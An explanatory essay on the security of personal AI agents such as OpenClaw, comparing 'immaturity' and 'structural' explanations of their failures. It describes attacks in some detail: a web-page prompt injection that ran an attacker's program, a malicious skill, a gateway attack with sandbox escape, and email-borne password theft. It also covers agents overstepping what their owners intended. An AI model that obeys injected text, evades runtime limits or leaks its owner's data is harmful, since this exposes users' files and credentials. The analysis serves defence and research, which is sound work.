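# Security of AI agents that have operating-system and network access

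## What these agents are, and two explanations of why they fail

An AI agent is a large language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The model itself only reads and writes text. Ordinary software around it, called the agent runtime, gives it a list of tools (run a command, write a file, send a message), checks its output for requests to use them, and carries those requests out. This lets an agent clear out someone's inbox instead of only explaining how to do it.

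Since late 2025, many people have installed these agents on their computers and connected them to their mail, chat accounts and passwords. Security researchers have found many problems with the agents but disagree about the cause. Some attribute the failures to young, hurried or careless projects and expect them to fade as the projects improve (the immaturity explanation). Others attribute them to properties that all such agents share (the structural explanation). Waiting for a better version is reasonable under the first explanation but unlikely to help much under the second.

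### One request, from start to finish

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) traces a routine request in which a user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

The message first reaches the gateway, the part of the runtime that receives messages and events and controls who may trigger the agent. It might check the sender against a list of approved accounts, or accept only people who have completed a pairing procedure. A web service or a timer can also trigger the agent.

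Next the runtime assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at one time. This includes standing instructions about the agent's name and manner, descriptions of the available tools, relevant notes from memory (such as the user's city), the earlier conversation, and the request itself. The standing instructions usually contain some security rules. Pirch and colleagues point out that these rules are only more text in the context, and that later text can override them.

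The model then writes a structured request to call the weather tool with this city and these dates. The runtime parses the request and executes it, though how it does so varies. In OpenClaw, the best-known agent of this kind, the runtime itself handles simple operations such as fetching a web page, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). It sends commands back through the gateway to a separate process on the user's machine. That process compares each command with a list of permitted ones, checks whether the user has approved it, and runs it. The command runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can reach, if the user has set one up. Otherwise it runs directly on the computer, with full access to files and other programs.

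The forecast comes back as text, and the runtime appends it to the context. The model then reads the whole context again and requests the next step, writing the spreadsheet. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a maximum number of steps. Then the runtime sends a closing message through the gateway.

The forecast and the user's request end up in the same context, one after the other. If the weather page had contained a sentence addressed to the agent, the model would have read that too. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text in the data the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction.

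Skills and memory let text stored earlier influence later runs of the loop. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. It describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tool calls as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different contexts. Pirch and colleagues say it is a common misconception that a skill is a small program with a fixed course of action. OpenClaw loads skills at the start of a session and, as Suwansathit and colleagues note, treats them as a trusted source of instructions. Memory consists of text files that the agent writes and the runtime later feeds back to the model, so an error or a hostile sentence that gets into memory can still steer the agent days later.

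### What access to the operating system and the network adds

An agent with operating-system access acts with the rights of a user account. If it can run commands, it can read any file its owner can read, which often includes saved passwords and the keys the agent uses to reach other services. It can install software and edit its own configuration, so the damage from one bad action may outlast the conversation in which it happened.

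Network access brings in text from strangers through web pages, emails and group chats. It also lets the agent send data out and affect other people, for instance by writing to them in its owner's name.

An agent with both operating-system and network access is more dangerous than an agent with only one of them. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, whose definition of an agent Pirch and colleagues use. Willison's "lethal trifecta" has three parts: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick a system that has all three into handing over the private data. Operating-system access provides the data, and network access provides the other two. A thief would have trouble getting files out of an agent with no connection, though the agent could still damage what is on the disk. If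 an agent has a connection but no files, there is less to steal, although a connected mailbox can hold plenty of private data. In practice the two kinds of access are hard to separate, because a command run on a networked computer can open its own connection, regardless of any limits on the agent's browsing tool.

Products differ widely in how much of this they do. An ordinary chat assistant responds when a person types, and any tools it has, such as web search, mostly run on the vendor's servers. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code also work with a developer's files and command line. Pirch and colleagues distinguish them from personal agents because their makers control the execution environment, tools and privileges more tightly. An always-on personal agent runs in an endless loop, waiting for events. It accepts commands over WhatsApp or Telegram, starts jobs on a timer with nobody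 at the keyboard, and can extend itself by installing skills or changing its own code.

These are differences of degree. Krebs on Security observes that established assistants like Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can also manage a mailbox or run programs, but that OpenClaw differs in acting without waiting for a prompt. Findings about coding agents therefore apply to personal agents where the two share the same loop and access, and apply less where the result depends on a vendor's controls.

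### OpenClaw

Most of the evidence concerns OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before taking its present name at the end of January 2026. It spread extremely fast, reaching about 388,000 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub) and 81,000 forks (copies that others can develop separately) by August 26, 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). In February, Steinberger announced on his site, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI and planned a foundation to keep the project open source. In July, OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* (2026) introduced the foundation, a US non-profit with the project's first full-time team and with OpenAI among its donors. Version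 2.0, released on August 30 with work from 933 contributors, changed every part of the software. Researchers like OpenClaw because anyone can read its code. Companies also frequently model their proprietary agents on open-source projects like this one, or fork them outright, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

### The case for immaturity

The immaturity explanation is plausible because OpenClaw was developed in a way that makes security holes likely. Steinberger used to make the releases alone. According to OpenClaw's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026), the project put out 106 releases in 230 days, most within a day or two of the previous one. Suwansathit and colleagues add that its sudden fame attracted security researchers when it had no mature process for handling their reports.

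Steinberger is the main defender of this view, in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* (2026). The post describes how the maintainers moved functions out of the core and into plugins to leave less to attack, scripted the releases and required a sign-off for each, and took on security help from larger companies. Incoming vulnerability reports fell significantly over the same months, which Steinberger credits to the hardening. The project's trust page takes a similar view, and says the project plans a full code review to "drive out deeply rooted systemic issues". The security company CertiK assumes much the same when it advises non-technical users to wait for "more mature, hardened versions". Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester and early critic who once built a fake malicious skill as a demonstration, now works on OpenClaw's security. Interviewed by Infosecurity Magazine, O'Reilly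 wants standardized reviews for skills, like those for mobile apps, but still treats the software with caution.

### The case for structure

Salvatore Gariuolo, a threat researcher at the security firm Trend Micro, gives the bluntest version of the structural explanation in *Beyond OpenClaw*, written in the first weeks after the tool became famous. He accepts that the reported flaws were real and needed fixing, but argues that "even if every identified flaw were resolved, the broader risks would not disappear." He reasons that an agent is useful because its owner has delegated authority to it, and that anyone who manages to steer the agent gets that authority too, without having to break anything. The model's behavior also varies with context and phrasing, so nobody can fully predict what it will do with the authority even when no attacker is present. On this account, exposed installations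 and bad settings are symptoms of a problem caused by delegation itself.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from OpenClaw's vulnerability reports, describing the weaknesses as "not merely ordinary software bugs". Many are familiar types, but the agent's chain of steps makes them worse: untrusted text influences the model, the model triggers tools, the tools reach sensitive resources, and poor logging hides what happened.

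One good reply is that operating systems have had to let untrusted people run untrusted programs for decades, and engineers learned to contain them without first making the users trustworthy. Pirch and colleagues base their paper on this parallel. They propose that the runtime treat the model as an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email, and enforce its limits regardless of the model's output. If that works, deceiving the model is no longer enough for an attack to succeed. Those who favor the structural explanation can answer that limits strict enough to stop every misuse would also stop much of what people bought the agent to do.

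Hardly anyone accepts only one of the two explanations. Steinberger concedes that nothing with tools, credentials and plugins "is safe by default". OpenClaw's security roadmap, *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* (2026), describes fixes for whole classes of bugs but explicitly makes no promise of "risk-free agents". Pirch and colleagues blame "the immaturity of the codebase" for some of what they found in OpenClaw and call other capabilities "insecure by design". The open question is how the failures divide between the two causes.

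### What each explanation predicts

| | Immaturity explanation | Structural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | Serious failures become rare as a project ages and gains staff | Simple bugs become rare, but the central failures persist |
| Differences between vendors | Large: careful teams do far better | Small, among products that can do the same things |
| Recurrence in independent code | Mostly coincidence: each project has its own bugs | The same failures appear in projects that share no code |
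| Effect of fixes | The flaw closes and stays closed | The failure returns by another route, or the fix removes something users wanted |

Each of these tests can mislead. The number of reports depends on how many people are looking, and Steinberger says that a published OpenClaw vulnerability is a career trophy for whoever finds it. A falling count could mean that the code is safer or that fewer people are looking, so the severity and type of the remaining flaws are more informative than the total. Vendors' scores have a similar problem, since a product can do well in a security test just by having fewer features to attack.

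Independence is the hardest condition to establish. Microsoft built its Scout agent on OpenClaw's code, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a protective wrapper around OpenClaw. If the same flaw turned up in all three, the other two could easily have inherited it from OpenClaw, so it would be weak evidence about agents in general. Even developers who write their own code may copy a popular design.

### Three meanings of "structural"

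The right-hand column of the table also combines claims that people describe with the same word. These claims need separating because they call for different remedies.

Sometimes "structural" refers to a limit of the model. Pirch and colleagues write that current language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, and that making them resistant to manipulation "seems infeasible in the foreseeable future". Such a failure should occur in any runtime that uses the model, however well engineers wrote the runtime. Better training could reduce it, but developers who only build on the model cannot eliminate it.

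Sometimes the word refers to a design choice that many products share but could change. Suwansathit and colleagues found that each layer of OpenClaw makes its own trust decisions, with no single policy covering all of them. An attacker can then chain small gaps across layers, and repairing one layer does not break the chain. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. Language models don't require either design. A failure belongs in this group if redesigning the agent can remove it while preserving what the agent does.

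This group is hard to distinguish from flaws caused by immaturity. Pirch and colleagues compare today's agents, with their loosely defined access to files and networks, to software from before operating systems existed. If that is right, some shared design choices reflect the immaturity of the whole industry and may improve with time. But the immaturity explanation usually implies that a project can outgrow its flaws by fixing bugs one at a time. A single project cannot fix these design choices that way, so they should be counted separately.

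The second explanation is that the access that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous. In Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026), an article for *Fortune*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the security concerns "pretty classic", mostly a matter of wrongly set permissions. But he also describes a "fundamental tension": more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. GitHub reports that users complained when OpenClaw's maintainers tightened the limits on what the agent could access, and that looser limits left the project open to security incidents. A failure is of this kind if it can be fixed only by removing an ability the agent's owner wanted. For example, an agent that answers its owner's email must be able to send email, however it is designed, so somebody has to decide how much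 of the risk to accept.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same failure. For example, a shared context is a design choice, but it is dangerous mainly because of the model's limits. In such cases, it is useful to ask which change would be enough to stop the failure.

People disagree about whether some cases are failures at all. When several people share one agent, one of them can often get it to reveal another's data. Pirch and colleagues attribute this to missing isolation between users, a problem that operating systems solved long ago. If they are right, the cause is a design choice that these agents share. Steinberger disputes that this is a flaw, because OpenClaw is meant for "one trusted person per agent" and anyone who shares an agent with someone they distrust has also shared its tools. Whether it counts as a failure depends on whom the agent is supposed to protect,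 and from whom.

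## Threat models: who can attack an agent, and what counts as a failure

A threat model describes what a system must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can already do, and which parts of the system the defenders trust. OpenClaw's maintainers and their critics often agree about what an agent did but disagree about whether it was a security failure, because they use different threat models.

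### The possible adversaries

A stranger whose text the agent reads needs less access than any other attacker. The stranger has no account and never contacts the agent, but can put the text in a web page, an email or a shared document. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this on OpenClaw in February 2026, in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. A user asked for a summary of a web page, and text planted in the page got the model to run a command that downloaded and started the attacker's program. OpenClaw did not ask the user to approve the command. The attack crosses the boundary between data and instructions and puts everything the agent can reach at risk. Suwansathit and colleagues describe advisories (published records of single vulnerabilities) in which hostile text could arrive in the details of a Slack channel, the headers of an error log or the name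 of a folder.

A contact is someone the owner has allowed to message the agent, such as a colleague in a shared workspace. Contacts can give instructions openly because the agent is supposed to do what they ask, but they may ask for things the owner never meant to share, like other people's conversations, passwords or control of the agent's settings. Agents often enforce the boundary between the contact's authority and the owner's weakly. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," rather than exotic exploits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* rates slow manipulation over many messages as a high threat, because it is harder to spot than a single hostile message. A stranger can also sometimes pose as a contact. For example, OpenClaw's connection to the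 chat program Nextcloud Talk used to recognize approved senders by display name, which any user could change.

A skill's author can attack an agent once the owner installs the skill. Suwansathit and colleagues trace one malicious skill, offered as a finance tool on OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub. Its files contained no executable code. Its instructions listed a helper program that the user supposedly had to install first, and the agent passed this on as if it were its own advice. An owner who followed the advice ran the attacker's program. The skill crossed the boundary between a third party's text and the owner's instructions, which the runtime loads in the same way. Permissions on the agent's tools could not have prevented this, because a person ran the program.

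A network attacker targets the gateway directly to gain control of the runtime, including the settings that are supposed to restrict the agent. The security boundary is the gateway's check on who is connecting. Exposing the gateway to the internet makes this attack easy, but a gateway that accepts connections only from its own computer can also be vulnerable. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes a case in which a user clicks a link and the web page connects to the local gateway through the user's browser. Researchers used that connection to change the agent's configuration, escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer itself. This is a fairly conventional web attack and, in MITRE's account, does not require fooling the model.

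When several agents work together, one of them can be the attacker. Someone who has taken over one agent, perhaps through a hostile web page, can use it to send messages to the others. Everything the other agents can reach is at stake, and the boundary is the separation between the agents' sessions. OpenClaw once stored a message from another agent exactly as if the user had typed it, so the receiving model had no way to tell the difference. The maintainers fixed this by labeling such messages. However, as of September 2026, OpenClaw's default settings still let any agent outside a sandbox read and message every other agent's sessions on the same gateway.

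Finally, an agent can do harm without an attacker. The entry point is an ordinary request, which the agent misreads or takes further than the owner wanted. Anything its permissions cover is at risk. The agent may cross no technical boundary, because the software allows each action, but still go beyond what the owner intended. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls this "harmful misoperation" and treats it as interacting with prompt injection, malicious extensions and badly secured installations. That seems right, because broad access makes an agent's mistakes worse and makes it more useful to an attacker.

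### What three published models count as a failure

Suwansathit and colleagues offer the most detailed map of an attack. They list ten attack surfaces, meaning places where an adversary can interact with the system: incoming message channels, skill distribution, the context, the gateway, the dispatch of tool calls, the checks on commands, the sandbox, the host computer, the connection to the model's provider, and messages between agents. They cross these with six stages:

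1. **Initial access:** hostile content enters the system.
2. **Context manipulation:** the attacker corrupts the text the model works from, so that the model produces the output the attacker wants.
3. **Execution:** the agent makes tool calls it would not otherwise have made.
4. **Credential access:** the attacker obtains keys or passwords that open up more than the agent could reach before.
5. **Privilege escalation:** the attacker gains further rights, often by rewriting the rules on what the agent may run.
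6. **Impact:** the attacker reaches the final goal, such as stealing data.

Five of the stages come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. The new stage, context manipulation, is not in ATT&CK, although MITRE's OpenClaw investigation for ATLAS, its separate catalogue for AI systems, includes prompt injection. At this stage the attacker doesn't have to run any code or break any rule. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that every system with a language model between input and execution has this stage, and that permission checks alone cannot deal with it because a request looks legitimate by the time it reaches the check.

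This structural claim is narrower than it may seem, because a permission check that can't recognize a malicious request can still refuse a dangerous one, whoever is behind it. The map also fits some adversaries poorly. It marks five of the ten surfaces as open to context manipulation but doesn't mark the gateway as a point of initial access, even though the web page in MITRE's case got in through the gateway.

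Pirch and colleagues treat the model as wholly untrusted. They assume that context manipulation will succeed and test whether the runtime's limits still hold. Their attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings, but can reach the agent only through messages or through things it consumes, such as skills, files and websites. They leave out attacks on the web management interface and assume that the pairing of new contacts is secure, which excludes much of what a network attacker or an impostor would try. Eleven of their sixteen test attacks start with a messaging contact and five with a skill. An attack succeeds if it reaches its goal against an agent with the recommended settings, which are mostly the defaults. They use these settings because they think a system should be secure without expert configuration.

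OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, the SECURITY.md file that defines the project's trust model, places much more trust in people. The maintainers trust the computer and its administrators, anyone who can edit OpenClaw's configuration or memory files, everyone who has authenticated to the gateway, and every plugin the owner has installed. Plugins run inside the gateway's process with all its rights. Like Pirch and colleagues, the maintainers do not trust the model: "The model/agent is **not** a trusted principal." The two threat models differ mainly over contacts. OpenClaw's maintainers expect people who share an agent to trust one another, and advise everyone else to run separate gateways.

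Under this policy, prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only if it gets past a boundary, such as authentication, tool rules, the sandbox or command approval. An early version of the policy, from February 2026, excluded prompt injection attacks without qualification. The maintainers do recognize the danger, and on OpenClaw's trust page they list injection through web pages, emails and documents among the documented attacks on all agent systems.

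The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), rated high severity, describes a gap in OpenClaw's list of settings that the model was not allowed to change. The software gained new settings faster than the maintainers extended the list, so a model under an attacker's influence could change some settings that affected security, and the changes could survive a restart. The maintainers accepted this as a vulnerability because the list was an explicit boundary between the model and the owner. They replaced the list with a short one of settings the model may change and blocked the rest.

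The problem with this definition is that it depends on which boundaries the owner has switched on. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and the project's own pages give conflicting accounts of the default for approvals. According to the trust page, the user must approve any command that is not on a permitted list. According to OpenClaw's page on the trust model, as of September 2026, commands run without approval prompts, which the page describes as "intentional UX". If the September page is right, an injected command on a default installation may have no boundary to cross.

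### One hostile email under three definitions

Suppose an agent reads its owner's email and can run commands. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to run a command that copies a file of saved passwords to an outside server. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model follows the hidden instructions. The outcome depends on the agent's settings, and the threat model defines whether it counts as a failure.

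| What happens next | Suwansathit and colleagues | Pirch and colleagues | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox or a permission blocks the command | Context manipulation succeeded, but the attack stopped before impact | No failure: the runtime did its job | No vulnerability |
| No sandbox or approval is switched on, and the passwords leave | The attack reached impact | The runtime failed | No vulnerability: the injection crossed no boundary |
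| The owner required approval, but the command ran without it | The attack reached impact, with privilege escalation on the way | The runtime failed | A vulnerability |

The middle row matters most because it is close to what HiddenLayer did with a web page. The stranger has the passwords, and OpenClaw's definition is the only one that doesn't count this as a vulnerability. Pirch and colleagues have a similar test, in which the agent reads a file containing a planted command. They count the attack as successful if the agent runs the command without explicit consent.

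The three threat models also suggest different remedies for the same theft. Readers of Suwansathit and colleagues would look for a way to stop the text from influencing the model, and for limits at each later stage. Pirch and colleagues would give up on securing the model and have the runtime block the command or the outgoing connection. OpenClaw's maintainers would tell the owner to turn on the sandbox and restrict the tools. That advice is sound, but it leaves the owner responsible for knowing that the email was dangerous.

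### The dispute over invalid reports

Steinberger has good reason to complain about the reports he receives. By April 30, 2026, people had filed 109 reports against OpenClaw as critical, and the maintainers had closed 95 as invalid. The example reports in OpenClaw's post on the subject just describe how the product works: the agent runs commands, plugins execute code, and someone who already holds the access token can do damage with it. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger also argued that a severity rating is a poor guide to practical exposure, and that AI tools can now produce reports faster than maintainers can evaluate them.

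However, some of the 95 may not be false alarms. The maintainers judged the reports themselves, under a policy they wrote. That policy excludes injections that cross no boundary, however much damage they do, and lets maintainers close a report as invalid if it lacks required details such as the exact lines of code. The total may therefore include baseless reports, incomplete reports, and accurate accounts of risks that the project has decided to accept.

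Critics say real flaws get dismissed this way. *OpenClaw MEDIA* (Gong, 2026) describes a flaw that let any member of a group chat obtain private files from the agent, including the key to its model provider. The attack worked even if the owner had denied the agent every tool, because the runtime attached files to replies in a separate step that the permission rules did not cover. By Gong's account, Steinberger committed a fix the day after the report arrived, and the project then closed the report as "not a vulnerability, out of scope". Gong learned of the fix only when the attack stopped working.

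OpenClaw's policy partly supports both sides. Under the policy, a group member who is allowed to message the agent shares its authority, so the maintainers could call the disclosure expected. But the policy also counts getting around tool rules as a boundary bypass, and an owner who has denied every tool would hardly expect the agent to hand out its keys. Gong seems to have the stronger argument, although this is one case and the account comes from the reporter.

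In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and reported serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers disabled guardrails and gave the agents administrator rights, broad command access and no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He is partly right here too. The administrator rights and disabled guardrails make the results less representative, but the missing sandbox doesn't, because OpenClaw runs without one by default.

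This dispute affects how far the vulnerability record can be used to judge whether agents are vulnerable because they are immature or because of their structure. OpenClaw's policy skews the record toward holes in particular boundaries, which maintainers can usually patch, and excludes injections that succeed because there was no boundary. Only 11 of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied concern the agent's context. Using that number to measure how often injection works would badly underestimate its success and make the immaturity explanation seem stronger than it is.

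## Arguments from security theory

Researchers usually give four arguments that even a carefully written agent would fail for structural reasons. One is specific to language models. The other three date from between 1972 and 1988 and concern ordinary programs on shared computers.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The argument from the model itself runs as follows:

1. The model receives its owner's instructions and strangers' text as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments).
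2. It cannot reliably tell which parts of the sequence have the right to give it orders.
3. The agent's actions depend on the model's output.
4. Therefore, someone who controls part of the text can sometimes control the actions.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL injection is possible when a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor asked for a name can type part of a command instead and change what the database does. Prepared statements prevent this. The programmer first sends the database a command with blanks, and the database works out the command's structure. The visitor's words go into the blanks only after that, and the database treats them as values whatever they contain.

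In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned developers against comparing the two attacks. He argues that a database treats instructions differently from data, while a model only predicts the next token. If a job applicant hides the sentence "approve this CV" in a CV, the model has nowhere to keep that sentence separate from its instructions. Developers can train the model to favor their instructions, or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish the two. David C does not prove that prompt injection is unfixable, but he thinks there is "a good chance" that it will never be fixed properly, and he advises developers to reduce its likelihood and limit the damage.

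### What the formal results prove

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, come closest to proving the argument. They study models that turn trusted and untrusted text into vectors (lists of numbers) by the same procedure, as standard language models do. Suppose a detector must guess from a vector whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible detector has an error rate of

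½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. For single tokens the overlap is certain, because "send" gets the same initial vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, the vectors also reflect the surrounding text, and there Pant and colleagues assume an overlap. Their measurements on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fit this assumption but do not prove it.

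The other main step in the argument is that training cannot guarantee that a model will treat all versions of a request alike. An attacker can express the same request in endlessly many ways, using other languages, odd encodings or meaningless extra characters, and training can cover only finitely many of them.

The theorem proves that there is no guarantee, but not that every model has an exploitable weakness, although the last step of the published proof moves from "cannot guarantee" to "fails". The property in the theorem also differs from resistance to prompt injection. It requires that the model's decisions about tools not depend on how a request is encoded, so a model that obeyed every hostile instruction in every encoding would satisfy it. Pant and colleagues exclude models that attach a permanent, unforgeable label of origin to each piece of text, and systems in which separate software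 authorizes the tools.

Two other results concern filters that screen text before the model reads it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a filter that rewrites dangerous prompts and leaves safe ones unchanged. They score each prompt for danger and count it as safe if its score is below a threshold. They also assume that the filter is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and that the space of prompts has no gaps. The filter leaves every prompt just below the threshold unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave some prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, and that prompt is not safe. The proof is computer-checked, but it establishes only that a borderline prompt gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition, roughly that danger rises faster near the threshold than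 the filter can reduce it. The theorem does not apply to filters that block prompts, because blocking is discontinuous.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a model that no fast filter can protect by blocking harmful prompts. The attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has time to open the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, so the prompt looks innocent to the filter. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and shows that some models cannot be protected in this way, though Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived.

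They conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. But none of these three theorems rules out runtime limits that work without recognizing hostile text, such as a ban on sending email to unknown addresses.

The theorems explain why a high detection rate gives limited assurance. Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade." If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 different emails would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates vary widely between models, but an attacker can usually try again.

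### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program that did damage without containing an ordinary bug. Customers of the computing company Tymshare could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the bills.

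Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the customer's permission to write the customer's files and its own permission to write in the directory, but no way to indicate which one it was using. Applied to agents, the argument is that an agent acts with its owner's authority and other people's text influences how it uses that authority, so those people can use authority they don't have. The operating system receives only a command from a program with the owner's rights. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection a confused deputy "in the original sense".

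Hardy proposed solving the problem with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. In Hardy's experience, systems built this way were usually smaller than conventional ones.

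Capabilities would help agents too, but less than they would help Hardy's compiler. An agent that only summarizes email could have a capability to read the mailbox and none to run commands, and a hostile email could not change that. But an agent that answers email must also be able to send it, and the model decides what to send after reading a stranger's message. Hardy's compiler always treated the statistics and the debugging output as separate, and only lacked a way to pass that distinction to the operating system. A model may mix up whose request it is carrying out, which is why David C describes models as "inherently confusable" deputies. An agent's designers can still choose how much authority to expose to that confusion.

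### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. The difficulty is easy to state:

1. The program can read the data and may be working for someone else.
2. It has some effect that an outsider can observe.
3. It has some control over that effect.
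4. Therefore, it can encode the data in the effect.

Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as writing a file that the program's owner can collect later. Less obviously, a program could hide information in the bill it sends the customer, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can measure. Lampson calls these storage, legitimate and covert channels, respectively. Total isolation would close all of them, but he considers it "quite impractical". According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that system designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but could close covert channels only with an unreasonable loss.

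The argument doesn't depend on a language model or a software bug, so better code alone does not answer it. Permitted channels can be restricted, however, so the common summary "any permitted channel can carry data out" is too strong. Lampson's remedy is to let the customer determine everything that goes into the channel. An easier one is to limit how much the channel can carry. An agent that must choose one of *n* fixed messages reveals at most log₂ *n* bits each time, if the timing reveals nothing. With four possible answers to a meeting invitation, it reveals at most two bits per invitation, so an attacker would need at least 64 invitations to extract a 128-bit key. If the agent can write its own reply, one invitation may be enough.

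Personal agents also violate Lampson's assumption that a confined program must remember nothing between uses, because their owners want them to remember. Information from a private conversation can therefore leave the computer days later in an unrelated message.

### Anderson's reference monitor

A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, requires that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that every access passes through it, and that it is small enough to analyze and test completely. The report applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. GCOS III suspended its memory checks during most of its own operations, so some accesses went unchecked. With its supporting software, it had 200,000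 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

A rule in an agent's standing instructions, such as "never send passwords to anyone", meets none of Anderson's requirements. An attacker can tamper with it, because later text in the same context can override it. Nothing ensures that the agent applies it every time, because no software checks emails against the rule before they go out. The rule is short, but the mechanism that carries it out is the entire model, which nobody can test completely. Li and colleagues used Anderson's requirements to audit common defenses and also found that prompt rules meet none of them. They gave partial credit on one requirement to methods that train the model to rank instructions by source.

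A rule that fails these requirements can still prevent some attacks, but nobody should rely on it as a security boundary. This argument does not apply to the same rule when the runtime enforces it, and Li and colleagues rate sandboxes as able to meet all three requirements. However, putting the check outside the model is not always enough. In the three coding agents they tested, the agent could write a file through the command line after its file tool had blocked the write.

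Even a perfect reference monitor does not solve Hardy's confused deputy problem, because it checks what a program may do but not on whose behalf the program is acting. Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's access to the billing file and allowed it because the compiler had permission. A monitor on an agent therefore protects only to the extent that the agent's permissions are narrow.

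### The lethal trifecta

Willison's trifecta is a practical test for data theft based on these ideas. The theft requires an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these three is enough to stop the theft, but other kinds of harm remain possible.

| Element removed | What this prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
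| Private data | Theft of the owner's files and messages | Hostile text can make the agent send messages in the owner's name or damage files it can write to |
| Untrusted content | Instructions from strangers | The agent can misunderstand its owner and delete the wrong files |
| Outward communication | Delivery of stolen data to the attacker | Hostile text can make the agent destroy files, change settings or save a false note in its memory |

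Hostile text can cause an agent to destroy files if the agent has permission to delete them. An agent can also destroy files by mistake, without any hostile text. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* gives deleted and overwritten files as examples of harmful misoperation. Willison's test covers theft, so an agent that passes it may still be unsafe to leave unsupervised with files that have no backup.

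Removing an element is also harder than it sounds. The address of a web image can carry data out when the image loads, as can the address of a link when the user clicks it. A mailbox contains both private messages and text from strangers, so an agent that can read it and send email has all three elements in one tool.

Willison lists 17 cases of this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, xAI and others. Such different companies are unlikely to have made the same mistake by coincidence, so the cases are fairly good evidence of a structural cause. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. These fixes blocked the theft but left the models as easy to instruct as before.

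### The replies

Employees also fall for deceptive emails, but organizations limit the damage by giving each employee limited authority, requiring a second signature for large payments and keeping records that let them reverse mistakes. Pirch and colleagues apply this reasoning when they treat the model as an untrusted user. It is a strong argument that an agent can be useful without being immune to deception. But it depends on dividing authority, and people install personal agents largely to avoid doing that. One agent may have access to its owner's email, files and passwords, with only the owner available to give a second signature. Agents that run the same model also share more weaknesses than employees do, so an email that deceives one agent may deceive thousands.

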